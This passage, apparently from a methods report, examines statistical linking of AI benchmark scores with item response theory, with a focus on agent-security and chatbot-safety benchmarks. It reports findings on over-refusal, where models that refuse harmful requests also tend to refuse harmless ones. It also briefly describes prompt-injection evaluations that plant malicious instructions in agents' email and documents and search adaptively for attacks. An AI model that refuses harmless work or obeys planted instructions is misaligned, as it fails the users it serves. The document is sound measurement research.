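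In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true resistance of each imaginary system and the true difficulty of each imaginary attack. A computer uses the IRT formula to calculate the chance that each system withstands each attack, then draws a 1 or 0 at random for every pair according to that chance. The analyst fits a model to the resulting table as if it were real data and compares the estimates with the true values. Repeating this many times shows how large the errors usually are.

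Simulation cannot show whether real agents follow the formula. If each simulated system has a single θ, two systems swap places between direct and indirect injection only by chance, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini swapped by wide margins in Agent Security Bench. A simulation that generates and fits its data with the same model therefore shows the best case for the estimates.

### Few systems and many items

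In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues ran 18,000 simulation conditions modelled on AI benchmarks. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generated responses under three common IRT models. Developers designed standard IRT software for human tests, which have many test-takers, few items and abilities that roughly follow a bell curve. AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more items, and the distribution of the models' abilities may be skewed, clustered or multi-peaked. Security data could easily be clustered, with undefended systems in one group and heavily defended ones far above them.

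Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the parameters:

- Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the items first, averaging over an assumed distribution of ability.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of parameter values.
- Variational inference replaces that sampling with a faster approximation.
- A pseudo-Siamese estimator trains a pair of neural networks.

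The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. This is a problem for agent security, where there are few systems and their abilities are probably clustered.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) cites a warning from Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. Bulut's own simulation of agent leaderboards looks more encouraging. It had 15 models and 6 scaffolds, with 30% or 60% of the 90 possible pairs tested, so each leaderboard had 27 or 54 systems. Each system was tested on 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, and the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true difficulties.

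The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bulut drew all abilities from normal distributions and gave every task the same discrimination, which makes estimation much easier. A correlation of 0.96 also leaves a fair amount of error, typically about 0.4 logits given that the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits.

The information formula gives nearly the same number. It works for items as well as for systems. If 30 systems each have a 50% chance of withstanding an attack, the standard error of the attack's estimated difficulty is 1/√(30 × 0.25), or 0.37 logits. An attack that defeats a typical system half the time could seem to defeat it from 33% to 67% of the time. If each system has a 90% chance of withstanding the attack, the standard error rises to 0.61.

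### How many test-takers psychometricians advise

Recommended sample sizes for human tests vary, but nearly all exceed 30 people. *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form*, a study of a personality questionnaire, reviews several recommendations. About 100 people are often enough for a Rasch model, while one recommendation for models with more parameters is about 500. Another is 250 people for a 30-item test and 500 to 750 for a test of 10 to 20 items. *Some recommendations for developing multidimensional computerized adaptive tests for patient-reported outcomes* cites simulations that suggest 500 to 1,000. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which applies IRT to language models, says that even 100 people are typically too few in human testing.

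These numbers are not strict limits. Ikeda (2026), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements*, notes that recommendations such as the 1,000 respondents in one set of health-measurement guidelines often rest on expert consensus. The errors themselves are more informative. *Estimability before accuracy* simulated classroom-sized tests with the two-parameter model. The true discriminations had a ceiling of about 2. With no missing answers, the results were:

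| Test-takers | Simulated data sets with a usable solution | Error in discrimination (a) | Error in difficulty (b) | Average of the largest estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 130 | 1.29 | 0.64 | 5.77 |
| 60 | 225 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 5.32 |
| 100 | 292 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 3.45 |
| 200 | 299 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 2.64 |

*(Errors are root-mean-square errors; for b, the median.)*

With 40 test-takers, the error in discrimination is more than half the largest true value, so an evaluator who picked the "most discriminating" attacks would mostly pick items whose estimates happened to be too high. The errors in difficulty are also large, but a Rasch model avoids some of them. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* explains that Rasch models can estimate anchor difficulties more precisely from small samples because they don't estimate discrimination.

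The Rasch model may rank systems almost as well as the two-parameter model. On 166 real runs of SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, Bulut found that the two-parameter model fitted better, but the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995. But every run included all 500 tasks. When systems are tested on different attacks, errors in the item parameters directly affect the comparison.

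Thirty systems may also provide less information than 30 people. If they consist of ten models, each with three defences, they share many weaknesses. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, warn that related models can violate the assumption of independent test-takers, and add that repeated queries to one model reduce noise but don't create new test-takers. Running an attack 20 times against one agent gives a good estimate of that agent's failure rate on that attack, but doesn't show whether the attack is strong in general or happens to suit that agent. If each system differs from the IRT prediction on each attack by about 1 logit, an attack's difficulty estimated from 30 systems has an error of at least 1/√30, or 0.18 logits, however many times evaluators repeat the runs.

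### Attacks without a finite difficulty

Some items have no finite estimate under maximum likelihood, which uses the parameters that make the observed results most probable. Suppose 30 systems, each with θ = 0, all withstand an attack. If the attack's difficulty is −3, the chance of that result is 23%. At −5 it is 82%, and at −7 it is 97%. Lowering the difficulty always makes the result more probable, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. For an attack that defeats every system, the estimate goes to plus infinity.

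Attacks that every system withstands are common when defences are good. If each of the 30 systems independently has a 95% chance of withstanding each attack, about 21% of the attacks will fail against all of them. If the chance is 99%, about 74% will.

Discrimination estimates have a similar problem. When an attack defeats every system below a certain resistance and none above it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated a grows without limit. Statisticians call this *perfect separation*, and it also affects ordinary logistic regression. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that small samples of test-takers increase the risk of both problems.

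Perfect separation is much more likely when systems fall into clusters. If 20 undefended systems are at θ = −1 and 10 defended ones are at θ = 3, an attack with b = 1 and a = 2 has a 98% chance of defeating each undefended system and a 2% chance of defeating each defended one. The chance that it defeats every undefended system and no defended one is 58%. For more than half of such attacks, the results would therefore put no upper limit on a and would place b only somewhere between the two clusters.

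The usual remedy is a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. A normal prior centred on zero makes extreme difficulties improbable, so the estimate stops where a more extreme value would lose more in prior probability than it gains in fit. For the attack that all 30 systems withstand, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 puts the most probable difficulty at −2.4, and a standard deviation of 2 puts it at −3.5. The data can't show which estimate is better. Attacks with true difficulties of −4 and −8 would probably get the same estimate.

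Priors also pull the other estimates towards the middle, most strongly where the data are weakest. This effect is called *shrinkage*. *Biases and Power for Groups Comparison on Subjective Health Measurements* reports it for people, whose estimated abilities varied less than the true simulated ones. Shrinkage hardly affects the estimate of a system's resistance when it is based on 1,000 attacks, but it can noticeably affect the estimate of an attack's difficulty when that is based on 30 systems.

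Shrinkage affects mean/sigma linking because the method relies on the spread of the anchors' difficulties. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1.5 logits on both benchmarks, so m should be 1. Benchmark A has almost no estimation error, while each difficulty on B has a standard error of 0.6. Without a prior, noise widens the spread on B to about 1.62, and m comes out at 0.93. With a prior that matches the true spread, shrinkage narrows it to about 1.39, and m comes out at 1.08. Both links would distort the distances between systems. Using Rasch calibrations for both benchmarks avoids this error because the analyst estimates only the shift k, but shrinkage can still bias k if the anchors are unusually strong or weak attacks.

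A *hierarchical* model sets the strength of the prior from the data, by estimating the spread of the item parameters from all the items together and using that spread as the prior for each one. König, Spoden and Frey (2022), in *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*, studied a version designed to avoid unintended shrinkage in small samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead used fixed priors for their two-parameter fits to chatbot safety benchmarks, because fits without priors were usually unstable even with up to 192 models.

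### Tables with gaps

IRT matters more for ranking when some scores are missing, and many are missing from published security results because developers test on different benchmarks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated this situation.

One of Kang's four examples imitates tests of security products. It has eight imaginary products and six types of attack, from port scans at a difficulty of −1.5 to state-backed intrusions at 2.0, but a third of the product-attack pairings have no result. A weak product faces only the three easiest attacks, while the strongest faces only the four hardest. Kang ranked the products by average success rate and by the two-parameter IRT model, then compared each ranking with the true order. The rank correlation was 0.81 for averaging and 1.00 for IRT. Averaging moved one product from third place to first and another from second to fifth.

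Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0% to 70% and the range of difficulties from 0.5 to 5 logits. When weaker systems tended to face easier items, the rank correlation fell as low as 0.24 for simple averaging but stayed at 0.993 or above for IRT. When results were missing at random, the correlation for simple averaging never fell below 0.77. Averages therefore mislead mainly when some systems face easier attacks than others.

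These results show that IRT can correct for uneven difficulty, but not that it would do so for real agents. Kang generated the responses from the two-parameter model and then fitted the same model, which Kang acknowledges favours IRT. The simulation also leaves out systems whose resistance varies by type of attack. Suppose one system has a resistance of 2 to direct injection and 0 to indirect injection, and another has a resistance of 1 to both. If evaluators test the first system only on direct injection, a model with one θ will rank it above the second. If they test it only on indirect injection, the model will rank it below, so the ranking again depends on which results are missing.

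Kang's security example also had unusually rich data, with 500 trials for every product and attack type it covered, so each success rate was known to within about two percentage points. A single run of an agent on one attack gives only a 1 or a 0. In *Estimability before accuracy*, missing answers made estimates from small samples considerably worse. With 40 test-takers, fitting the two-parameter model directly to the incomplete data gave a usable solution in 64 data sets instead of 130, and the error in discrimination rose from 1.29 to 2.34.

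Kang also kept the table connected, with at least two items for every system and at least three systems for every item. If one group of systems has been tested only on InjecAgent and another only on AgentDojo, nothing connects the two scales, but software with a prior will still produce a ranking. If the prior gives every system the same expected resistance, the ranking effectively depends on the assumption that the two groups are equally resistant on average, and the output may not show this.

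### Thirty systems and a thousand attacks

A table of 30 systems and 1,000 attacks gives much better estimates for the systems than for the attacks. Each system has 1,000 results, so if it withstands about 90% of the attacks, the standard error of its resistance is about 0.1 logits. The real error may be several times larger if many attacks share an attacker goal. Each attack has only 30 results, which give a rough estimate of its difficulty and very little information about its discrimination.

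The number of systems is a more serious constraint than the number of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a benchmark of 1,318 items by marginal maximum likelihood with priors, although a thousand items is near the limit of some older software. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) cites advice to use fewer than 1,000 because IRT packages may otherwise fail to converge or may reach a poor solution, and it caps its own item sets at 500.

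A Rasch model with a hierarchical prior is a sensible first choice for such a table. Analysts can also estimate the difficulty of groups of attacks, such as those with the same goal or wording, and let individual attacks vary around the group average. Bulut similarly modeled part of a task's difficulty as depending on its features. In the simulation, the estimated effect of task size averaged 0.60, against a true value of 0.6.

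Imprecise difficulty estimates can still link two benchmarks, because their errors partly cancel across the shared attacks, called anchors. If two benchmarks share 20 attacks and each has results from 30 different systems, the shift between the two Rasch scales has a standard error of about 0.12 logits when systems withstand half the anchors, and 0.19 when they withstand 90%. This assumes that the anchors' results are independent and that their true difficulties are the same on both benchmarks. Linking through six or seven common systems instead of common attacks gives far fewer points for detecting disagreement between the benchmarks.

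Evaluators can check their own table by simulating from their fitted model, which, according to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues recommend. For a security benchmark, they would generate several hundred artificial tables with the estimated parameters and the same pattern of gaps, refit each one, and see how often the ranking and the link change. A second round should deliberately break the assumptions, for example by giving each system separate resistances to direct and indirect injection while still fitting one θ. If a realistic difference between the two resistances changes the ranking, the original table can't support a single scale, even if its reported standard errors are small.

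## Capability benchmarks that have been linked

Simulated systems follow the IRT formula because the analyst designed them to. The evidence on real systems comes mostly from tests of knowledge and skill, where evaluators have put dozens of benchmarks on shared scales. In these tests, which involve no attacker, ability means how well a model answers questions or completes tasks, and a difficult item is one that few models answer correctly or complete.

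### A scale built from average scores

The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores that a complete table would contain, and fitted this equation:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

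C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The equation has the same form as the two-parameter IRT model, but each data point is a model's average over a whole benchmark instead of a pass or fail on one question. This changes the meaning of the slope, which here reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. As capability rises, scores climb quickly from near 0% to near 100% if the questions are about equally hard, and slowly if they range from easy to very hard.

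Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% for these two models, which hardly separates them. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 5, it predicts 3% and 85%. Neither model has to be run on both benchmarks, as long as enough other models have been. Those other models form a common-system link. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer scores because such models do little to link benchmarks.

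The scale was checked against a measure that was not part of it, the *time horizon* estimated by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75% on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models was 62%, so combining benchmarks added information.

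The scale fitted some developers' models better than others. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Psychometricians would call this differential functioning of whole benchmarks, with models grouped by developer. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

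When the model is fitted to averages, splitting a benchmark into two halves doubles its influence on the fit, although the questions are the same. A security index built this way would count AgentDojo four times if its email, banking, travel and Slack results were entered as separate scores. Averages also don't show which items behave oddly, so an analyst can't screen anchors. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because nearly all the models tested on them score close to zero, where the curve is flat. Security benchmarks on which every well-defended system has an ASR near zero would have the same problem at the other end of the curve.

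The public index uses a more convenient scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which fixes the zero and the unit. The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. In 2026 it moved to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, while the two reference models are 20 points apart.

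Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, so adding data about other models can change a model's value. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160, even if its own general index is 155. To get a domain index, a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain, because results outside that range are too noisy. Many well-defended agents would not meet that requirement on the published injection benchmarks.

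Scores produced with the same software are not necessarily on the same scale. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for internal use and added its own unpublished benchmarks. Most of the roughly 300 models it included came from Epoch's public data, but too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones for the internal scores to be compared directly with Epoch's.

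### Adding new datasets question by question

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed-parameter calibration to individual questions. It used two collections of results, one covering 395 models on six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard and the other covering 428 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects were treated as separate datasets.

A group of reference models answers the first dataset, and the analyst fits a two-parameter item response model that allows each of them several abilities. The analyst then groups questions with similar parameters and keeps the most typical question from each group as an anchor. The reference models also answer each new dataset, and the analyst estimates its parameters while holding those of the old anchors fixed. Later models answer only the anchors, up to 100 per dataset, and the analyst uses the fitted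 equations to predict their scores on all the questions.

These anchors differ from those in a school test because no question appears in two datasets. The reference models link the datasets by answering both the old and the new questions.

At each step, Habba and colleagues held out the test models' full accuracy on the newest dataset and predicted it. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the predicted and true rankings had a correlation of at least 0.9. The error stayed stable as they added datasets, so holding the old parameters fixed did not make errors accumulate.

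These results are less impressive than they seem, because the test models had already answered 100 questions from the relevant dataset. Without IRT, the average score on 100 random questions would miss a true accuracy of 50% by about 4 points on average. Habba and colleagues compared random sampling with fixed-parameter calibration and found rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94, respectively, on the Leaderboard data. On MMLU with 50 questions per subject, random sampling was marginally ahead, at 0.91 against 0.90. IRT helped most with small samples, raising the correlation from 0.82 to 0.88 with 25 questions per dataset on the Leaderboard.

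The experiment therefore demonstrates prediction, mostly of results on a test from results on part of the same test. Equating would require evidence that a model's result on the mathematics anchors could replace its result on the common-sense anchors, and the use of several abilities per model suggests that it could not.

Two findings matter for anyone who wants to link attack benchmarks this way. First, choosing the questions with the highest discrimination as anchors gave much larger errors than choosing typical ones, which supports the school-testing advice that anchors should resemble the whole test. Second, on the Leaderboard data, results were unstable with 25 reference models and reliable with about 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough, perhaps because its 57 subjects share a format and are more alike than the Leaderboard's six datasets.

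Li and colleagues, who linked subsets of each benchmark through more than 3,000 shared models, also checked whether the IRT model fitted. Their five benchmarks scored between 0.044 and 0.069 on a standard measure of misfit, where values below 0.05 are good and values above 0.10 are poor. TinyBenchmarks, an earlier project, tried to estimate up to 15 abilities from 395 models, and its calibration failed the same check on all five benchmarks.

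But before fitting the model, Li and colleagues removed questions that more than 95% of models got right and questions whose results barely correlated with the total score, so the good fit applies only to the questions that were left. The same filter on attack data would remove any attack that more than 95% of systems withstand, which might be most of the attacks in a benchmark of well-defended agents. It would also remove attacks that work mainly against otherwise resistant systems, which a security evaluator would want to keep.

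### Predicting benchmarks a model has never taken

A harder test is to predict a model's results on benchmarks from which it has answered no questions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks within one evaluation framework. They calibrated the questions on 55 models, then gave each of the other 10 a few questions from one set of tasks and predicted its accuracy on a separate set of 112 tasks.

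After 16 well-chosen questions, the average error was below 7 percentage points. Projection across benchmarks works because models that do well on one kind of question tend to do well on most others. Krumdick and colleagues built this into their equation by giving each model one general ability that affects every question, plus several narrower ones. Their equation predicted better than an equation with a single ability per model.

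Increasing the number of questions from 16 to 128 helped little. The error was still about 5 to 6 points, although eight times as many questions should cut pure sampling error by almost two-thirds. Most of the remaining error probably comes from real differences between tasks, which more testing on other tasks would not remove. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems, which raises the correlations between tests.

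The correlations are lower among models that are closer in ability. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading models on fixed benchmarks and on open-ended user requests, for which a separate model trained on human preferences scored the responses. The two rankings had correlations of 0.77 for coding, 0.70 for general knowledge and 0.57 for mathematics. All three are below the 0.866 that Dorans proposed as a minimum for a concordance, although his threshold applies to ordinary correlations and these are rank correlations.

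Li, Huang and colleagues then fitted both sources jointly, with one ability per model, which produced a single ranking in each area. In mathematics, that ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the benchmark ranking but only 0.73 with the preference ranking. A joint fit always produces a common scale, even when the sources disagree. In that case, the scale is a compromise that depends on how much data each source supplies and how the analyst weights it.

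### Linking two versions of a test

Two versions of one test ought to be the easy case. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined two such links using systems that had taken both versions, and regressed new scores on old ones:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

Here g is the transformation applied to the score, such as the logarithm or logit. If the slope β is 1, the new version shifts every system's transformed score up or down by the same amount. Any other slope also stretches or compresses the distances between systems.

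METR replaced version 1.0 of its Time Horizon measure with version 1.1, and seven systems had results on both. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the slope of the version 1.1 results against the version 1.0 results was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1. If one system's time horizon was 16 times another's on version 1.0, the best estimate for version 1.1 is 28 times, and the ends of the interval give 17 and 47 times. A time horizon that doubled every six months on version 1.0 would double about every five months on version 1.1, with no change in the systems.

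A link is still possible when the slope is not 1, because mean/sigma linking estimates the unit m to allow for this. Rasch linking only adds a constant, so a slope other than 1 rules it out. The regression may also understate the stretch, because random error in the old scores pulls its slope towards zero. Costa presents the regression as a diagnostic, not as a full linking model.

The other pair was MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions, more demanding reasoning and a different set of answer options. For the six systems with both scores, the slope depended on how Costa expressed the scores:

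| How the scores are expressed | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 (95% interval 0.793 to 1.159) |
| Probit, a similar S-shaped scale | 1.043 |
| Raw percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm | 1.984 |

A difference in difficulty can explain the gap between the logit and raw slopes. Suppose the new test is exactly 1 logit harder for every model. A model with 80% on the old test gets 60% on the new one, and a model with 90% gets 77%. The difference between them grows from 10 points to 17 because strong models' scores were compressed near the old test's ceiling. On the logit scale, the difference is the same on both tests. ASRs are also compressed near zero, so linking attack benchmarks in raw percentages is likely to stretch the distances between models even if the benchmarks differ only in difficulty.

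The logit slope of 0.976 is only weak evidence for IRT because it comes from six systems. The interval allows for the new test compressing differences by as much as a fifth or stretching them by as much as a sixth. According to Costa's power calculation, the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for links of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 common systems for the MMLU pair and 31 for the METR pair, assuming the same noise and spread of scores.

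To see how such errors would affect attack rates, suppose a link is correct at an ASR of 50% and the analyst assumes a slope of 1. A system 2 logits more resistant than that point has an ASR of 12%, and the analyst converts it to 12%. If the true slope is 1.1, the correct converted ASR is 10%, a small difference. If the true slope is 1.25, it is 8%. At that slope, a system 4 logits more resistant than the 50% point, with an ASR of 1.8%, should convert to 0.7%, so the analyst's figure is more than twice the correct one.

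Choosing common systems with widely spread scores on the old benchmark can make the estimated link more precise without running more systems. The standard error of the slope is inversely proportional to that spread and to the square root of the number of systems, so doubling the spread reduces the error about as much as quadrupling the number of systems. An evaluator who can run only ten agents on both benchmarks should therefore include some very weak and some very strong ones, with several in between to show whether the relationship is curved.

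Published results rarely provide such a panel. Costa's audit covered 62 systems, 35 of them open-weight, and the 26 that had a METR time horizon were all closed. A benchmark run only on open-weight models would therefore have no systems in common with METR's, however many results each had.

### The same questions in eleven languages

Linking through common items assumes that an item keeps its difficulty in a new setting. Translation is a fairly mild test of this assumption, since the question and the correct answer stay the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 general knowledge questions in seven languages. They calibrated the items separately in each language and compared the results.

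The difficulties agreed only moderately between languages. On the mathematics problems, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50. It was 0.72 between German and Russian and 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discriminations barely agreed, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Estimation error explains only part of this. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and calibrated each half separately, the two halves agreed strongly within each language. However, all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and difficulties might vary less between languages for larger models that handle Telugu as well as French.

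They then tested for differential item functioning. For each language, they linked its scale to English using the quarter of the questions with the steadiest difficulty ranks as anchors, then checked whether each remaining question was easier or harder than the link predicted. The instability came from particular questions rather than whole languages. This is encouraging because an analyst can drop bad anchors one at a time. But choosing the steadiest questions requires data from several settings before the link exists, and few attack cases have such data.

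The poor agreement on discrimination is a reason to use simple item response models. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the questions and checked whether it ranked held-out models in the same order as the full set. On the knowledge questions, selection by Rasch difficulty gave a median correlation of 1.00. The two-parameter model, which adds discrimination, gave 0.83, and a three-parameter model, which also allows for guessing, gave 0.69.

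Moving an attack from one agent benchmark to another usually changes more than a translation does, so the difficulty of copied attacks will probably be no more stable than the difficulty of these questions was. An evaluator should probably include enough anchors that several can be dropped.

### A government evaluator's scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses IRT in its official assessments. CAISI (2026) fitted a Rasch model to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It gave equal weight to five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also controlled the agent scaffold and the token budget so that differences in test conditions would not be mistaken for differences in ability.

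CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 75% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models.

Results on the individual benchmarks are more mixed. Opus was well ahead on abstract reasoning (63% against 46%) and on a private test of rewriting programs in other languages (60% against 44%). DeepSeek was slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. Those leads were only one to five points, and some may be due to chance, but a Rasch model with Opus at 999 and DeepSeek at 800 predicts that Opus will lead on every benchmark. The 199-point gap is an average over a particular mix of subjects.

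The result depends on the choice of benchmarks. On those in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then roughly two months old. On CAISI's suite, which included private tests, V4 was level with GPT-5, then eight months old. The stated margin of ± 28 points does not reflect so large a difference. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing the results, which protects against picking favourable benchmarks, but another evaluator could commit in advance to a different suite and get a different gap.

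CAISI also used the fitted model to estimate DeepSeek's full score on one cybersecurity benchmark, 32%, from its results on only some of the 285 challenges. Habba and colleagues tested this kind of prediction, from part of a benchmark to the whole, and it is the best-supported use of IRT.

### From questions to attacks

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published two months later, covers both capability and agent security. CAISI fitted one IRT scale to all capability areas and another to cybersecurity alone, but it reported agent security as plain attack success rates.

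CAISI's results are hard to put on an IRT scale because it selected or searched for attacks separately for each model. Its private benchmark, HijackEval, places malicious instructions in an agent's simulated email, calendar and documents. CAISI used a development set to find which of 31 public attacks worked best for each combination of model, attacker task and type of content. It then reported that attack's success rate on separate test cases. In a second experiment, an automated program searched for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood all the public attacks, but the automated search succeeded against it, after more attempts than for other open-weight models and fewer than for the closed American models.

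Real attackers also pick whatever works, so this is a sensible way to measure security, but it means the models no longer face the same items. Suppose attack 1 succeeds against model A 60% of the time and against model B 5% of the time, while attack 2 does the reverse. The best-attack ASR is then 60% for both models. A benchmark that used only attack 1 would make B look far more secure, and one that used only attack 2 would favour A. Unlike exam questions, attacks can also change in response to a model's success, because an attacker who fails can rewrite the attack.

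Much of the linking method would still work on a fixed set of attacks. Evaluators could hold the difficulty estimates for old attacks constant while adding new attacks, use Rasch models to avoid unstable discrimination estimates, and run the same chosen agents on every benchmark. They would need more agents than most security studies have tested, going by the 100 reference models that Habba and colleagues needed on varied datasets and the 23 to 31 common systems in Costa's calculation.

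Agent security benchmarks are less likely to show the same strong correlations. Capability benchmarks can be linked through sparse data because scores on nearly all of them depend on one general ability, and agreement among agent benchmarks is lower. Debenedetti and colleagues even found that more capable models were easier to attack in AgentDojo. Errors of the same size would also matter more. An error of 7 points makes little difference for a model that scores 60% on a mathematics test, but it could turn an ASR of 2% into 9%.

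An evaluator could try to bring adaptive attacks back into the framework by treating the search as the item, for example "the best attack this program finds in 50 attempts". Every agent would then face the same item, and the evaluator could estimate its difficulty in the usual way. The estimate would hold only for that program and that number of attempts, and it would be out of date as soon as someone wrote a better search.

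## Item response models fitted to chatbot safety benchmarks

Chatbot safety benchmarks resemble attack data more than mathematics or coding tests do. Most of their items are harmful requests, which a model passes by refusing. The items are still simpler than agent items, because the model usually reads one prompt and writes one answer, which a judge marks. In this section, θ is a model's tendency to give the response a benchmark rewards.

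In the largest such study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave 5,255 items from eight benchmarks once to each of 192 chat models, which ranged from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They removed items without valid scores and items on which every model got the same result, leaving 5,067. They fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, then looked for broader abilities, or *factors*, that could explain the results across benchmarks.

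| Benchmark | What it tests | Scored by | Items kept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
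| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | Text matching | 200 | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text-similarity model | 817 | Truthfulness |

### How well the item estimates hold up

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether discrimination estimates were stable by randomly splitting the chatbots into two halves and fitting an item response model to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and compared their values in the second. Without priors, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, averaged over ten splits. With priors on the item parameters, they kept 68% and 76%.

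These halves had up to 96 models each, so the same list drawn from 30 agents would probably be even less stable.

Whether discrimination is worth estimating depends on the statistical criterion. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks. By the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, Rasch was the better model on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty and keep the two-parameter model because the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. That choice is reasonable with almost 200 language models, but less so with 30.

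### More than one kind of safety

The factor analysis used the 134 models that had a valid score on every retained item. It tested how few underlying abilities could reproduce the correlations between the models' eight θ values. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted badly, with an error (RMSEA) of 0.32, when a close fit is below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

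The evidence for three factors is weaker than the evidence against one. A second measure of fit passed its usual threshold only with three factors, but RMSEA never indicated a close fit, and one version of a standard test for the number of factors indicated two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with several abilities directly to the individual responses. Adding a second ability improved the prediction of held-out models far more than adding a third. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

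The θ values from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89. Both benchmarks have correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Capability benchmarks rarely have such negative correlations with each other. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA are also negatively correlated, at −0.56.

Benchmarks' labels are a poor guide to which ones agree and could share a scale. Five of the benchmarks test the refusal of harmful requests, but they do not all fall under one factor. AdvBench falls under the same factor as Health-ORSC, and Do-Not-Answer falls under the same factor as TruthfulQA.

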